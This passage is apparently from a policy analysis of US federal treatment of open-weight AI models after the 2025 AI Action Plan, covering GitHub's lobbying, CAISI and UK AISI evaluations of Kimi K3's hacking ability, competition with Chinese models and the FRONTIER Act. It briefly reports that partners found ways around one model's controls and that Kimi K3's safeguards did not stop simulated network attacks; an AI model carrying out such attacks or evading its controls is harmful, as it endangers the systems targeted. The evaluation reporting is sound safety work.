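The Plan's support for open models was also less of a break with the Biden years than it may seem. In July 2024, after reading comments from GitHub and others, the NTIA published a report on open weights that recommended monitoring the risks and did not call for immediate restrictions. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, a commentary on the Plan, describes that report as "far more positive on open models" than earlier policy, but says it had little power to set the agenda.

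The Plan's section on open models doesn't mention liability or distinguish upstream developers from deployers. GitHub had also wanted federal guidance on which model abilities might weigh against an open release, and the section offers none. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) notes that the White House also did not encourage federal agencies to use open-source AI. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, had suggested using government purchasing rules to create a market for it.

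The Action Plan comes closest to legal protection in a separate section on red tape, which orders a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The review could help an open-source developer under investigation, but it would help a seller of closed models just as much, and it does not affect private lawsuits.

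### Why a match does not show influence

For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the filings of 721 organisations. Of these, 156 (about 3%) concerned open source. Common requests were for money and computing power to develop open models, a national repository of models and datasets, and work on the risks of release. The White House took up the request for computing power, but the Action Plan's section on open models includes no repository and no direct funding for model development.

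Hugging Face had asked for public research infrastructure and wide access to computing, especially for smaller developers. The Open Source Initiative, in joint comments with another group, had supported the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the federal programme of shared computing. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, NAIRR already had support from both parties in Congress. The White House could therefore have arrived at this part of the Plan without being influenced by the filings.

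A better sign of GitHub's influence would be a proposal that few others made. GitHub's 2024 filing made some, such as a procedure for notifying users when a developer recalls a model, but the Action Plan's section on open models has nothing like them. It contains the popular ideas, as one would expect if GitHub had made no difference. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support for open models unexpected and reported that some officials had worried about helping China, so somebody may still have persuaded the administration.

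### What the government has done since

The White House recommended five actions to support open models. The most novel was a financial market for computing power. Buying a lot of computing power often requires a long contract with a large cloud provider, which few universities can afford. In a spot market, a university could buy one week of computing at today's price, and in a forward market it could fix the price of a week next spring.

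*America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, covers progress up to 27 August 2026.

| Recommended action | Result by 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Help build a financial market for computing power | No federal market; Nvidia and six financial institutions have announced preliminary private agreements |
| Work with technology companies to give researchers more resources through NAIRR | NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students |
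| Prepare NAIRR for lasting operation | None reported |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research and development | None reported |
| Have the NTIA bring people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models | None reported |

The NAIRR figures are hard to credit to the Plan because the pilot was already running when the Plan came out. It is unconfirmed whether agencies completed any of the last three actions by December. The Wilson Center judged that the government had completed a public administrative step for seven of the Plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. The center couldn't verify progress on 33.

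The administration has been more active against state regulation. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Its lawsuits could eventually help developers who object to a state law, as GitHub did in California, but a court victory over one law wouldn't protect them from others.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also evaluated what foreign AI models can do. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the Action Plan for CAISI's first study of the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's later studies provide some of the best evidence on the disputes the Plan left open.

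### How much risk open weights add

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports the results.

One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The evaluators measured how far each model got, from triggering a flaw to running its own code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking. Kimi K3 never ran its own code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

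The evaluators also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished it six and seven times out of ten.

Supporters of open models can argue that Kimi K3 adds little, since four publicly released closed models have finished the same attack and some do it far better. But the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions keep them on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may therefore have to choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that complies. To estimate marginal risk, the evaluators would also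 have to test the closed models with their safeguards on.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. That is a real risk for a small business with old software, but the test provides little evidence about the risk to a well-defended bank and none about biological weapons.

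The risk also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. CAISI (2026) measured this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, using nine benchmarks in five fields. It adapted a method for scoring exams, which assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty. The chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. On the scale that CAISI used to report ability, every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a question that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of answering, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed more than 90% of the time.

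CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that the public can't access. Still, CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, and other measures give a smaller gap. On benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

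An eight-month lag between closed and open models supports the case for open models, because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download anything as good. It also supports critics' concerns, because it implies that in eight months anyone may be able to do, without supervision, whatever the best closed model can do today.

### Releases that nobody can recall

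Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories of the July open letter accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Critics can point out that access to a closed model can still be restricted after release. In June 2026, Anthropic's partners reported ways to get around the controls on one of its models, and the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to it, as the Wilson Center recounts. The government could do this because people reached the model through a service, and the restriction would have come too late if they had already downloaded the weights.

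The same episode also supports the case for open weights. A foreign hospital that had built its records system on that model could have lost access through no fault of its own. Running an open model on its own machines would have avoided that risk. Supporters can fairly say that this security is a large part of the value of open weights.

Testing a model before release is more important because nobody can undo the release, though this doesn't make any particular release dangerous. The evaluators published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. That left very little time to act on a bad result, and neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to wait.

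### Anonymous and malicious deployers

GitHub wants legal duties to fall mainly on deployers, which works if regulators can find the deployer and the deployer fears a penalty. When a thief runs a downloaded model at home, the thief is the deployer. He is already breaking the law, so another legal duty is unlikely to change his behaviour. Critics conclude that the law has to apply to the model's publisher, whom regulators can identify and find.

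Supporters can answer, as GitHub did about a national ban, that the thief would use a foreign model instead. This argument is strongest where foreign open models are as good as American ones, as they increasingly are. It would be weaker for an American model with a dangerous ability that no foreign open model has.

The companies that rent out computers offer a partial solution to the problem. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who wanted to run the model would have to rent machines from a company that a regulator can identify. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat computing power as a separate component of AI openness, alongside data, source code and weights. The distinction is useful here because free weights do not come with free access to the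 machines needed to run them. But smaller models run on ordinary hardware, and a criminal can rent machines from a careless company abroad.

None of these government evaluations measured how often anonymous users misuse downloaded models, so both sides rely more on reasoning than on data. Duties on deployers may be enough for careless companies but not for criminals, and it isn't clear that duties on publishers would do much better while good foreign models are available.

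### Openness and competition with China

Supporters of American open models worry that the world is already building on Chinese ones. The investment firm a16z reports that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025. It also reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because a16z invests in AI companies and one person can download a model many times, these figures warrant some caution. But CAISI also saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier in November 2025, and the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* calls Kimi K3 the world's leading open-weight model.

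If the United States restricted open models, developers elsewhere would keep improving them. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would only cut Americans off from that work.

Critics can reply that the American lead is in closed models, and that a company which published the weights of its best model would immediately give its Chinese rivals months of progress. The Wilson Center describes Anthropic as an "ardent opponent" of open-source AI, while Nvidia leads an alliance that supports it. Both have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. A company could also compromise by publishing a good model to compete with Chinese open models and keeping its best one closed to keep part of its lead.

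Price is becoming important too. CAISI's 2025 study found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini is a closed model, so this doesn't show how American open models would compare.

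### How current federal proposals would treat open weights

Congress may soon order that comparison. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from using American open models and compare them with models from foreign adversaries. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). Like the Plan, the bill promotes open models. Its sponsor's summary doesn't mention protection from liability.

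The administration has also reportedly favoured American open models by exempting them from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so its reasons for the exemption are hard to assess. The exemption seems difficult to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can reverse an open release. Meanwhile, the Washington Examiner reported that, after the launch of Kimi K3, officials and lawmakers were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models.

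The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. Publishing such a model would therefore count as deploying it, which removes the distinction between the two that GitHub relies on.

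The duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on its uses, limits and risk assessments before or at release.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed outside organisation to check whether it controls catastrophic risks adequately.

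Most volunteer projects would fall outside the bill because they are small, whether or not they are open. The bill also has its own version of marginal risk, which disregards information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model". GitHub's version also took into account what other AI models can do.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or release for 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. The order would cover modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who already had a copy could probably keep using it, so the power would be most useful before the weights were released.

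The bill is less clear about people who adapt someone else's model. Suppose the developer in the veterinary example had started from a model above the threshold. Her version would probably count as a frontier model too, because the bill includes the computing used to train the original. She probably wouldn't count as a frontier developer, since she used very little computing herself, but the bill doesn't rule it out. If she did count as one, she would have to publish a report before uploading her model or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

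States could no longer impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. They could still regulate deployers and users. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. California's AI Transparency Act would probably survive because it covers marking AI-generated content.

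ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the first decision about releasing a dangerous model to developers, who have a strong incentive to go ahead. This matters more for open weights, because the government can't correct a bad decision afterwards. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to committee in July and had seen no further action by September.

An earlier US House draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has a section on supporting maintainers of critical open-source projects. According to Cybersecurity Dive, maintainers would receive federal grants for patching and security checks, and AI companies would have to give them access to advanced models that find and fix flaws. This resembles GitHub's request for help instead of burdens, though it applies to software rather than model weights.

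Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the duty of care would apply to someone who only publishes model weights.
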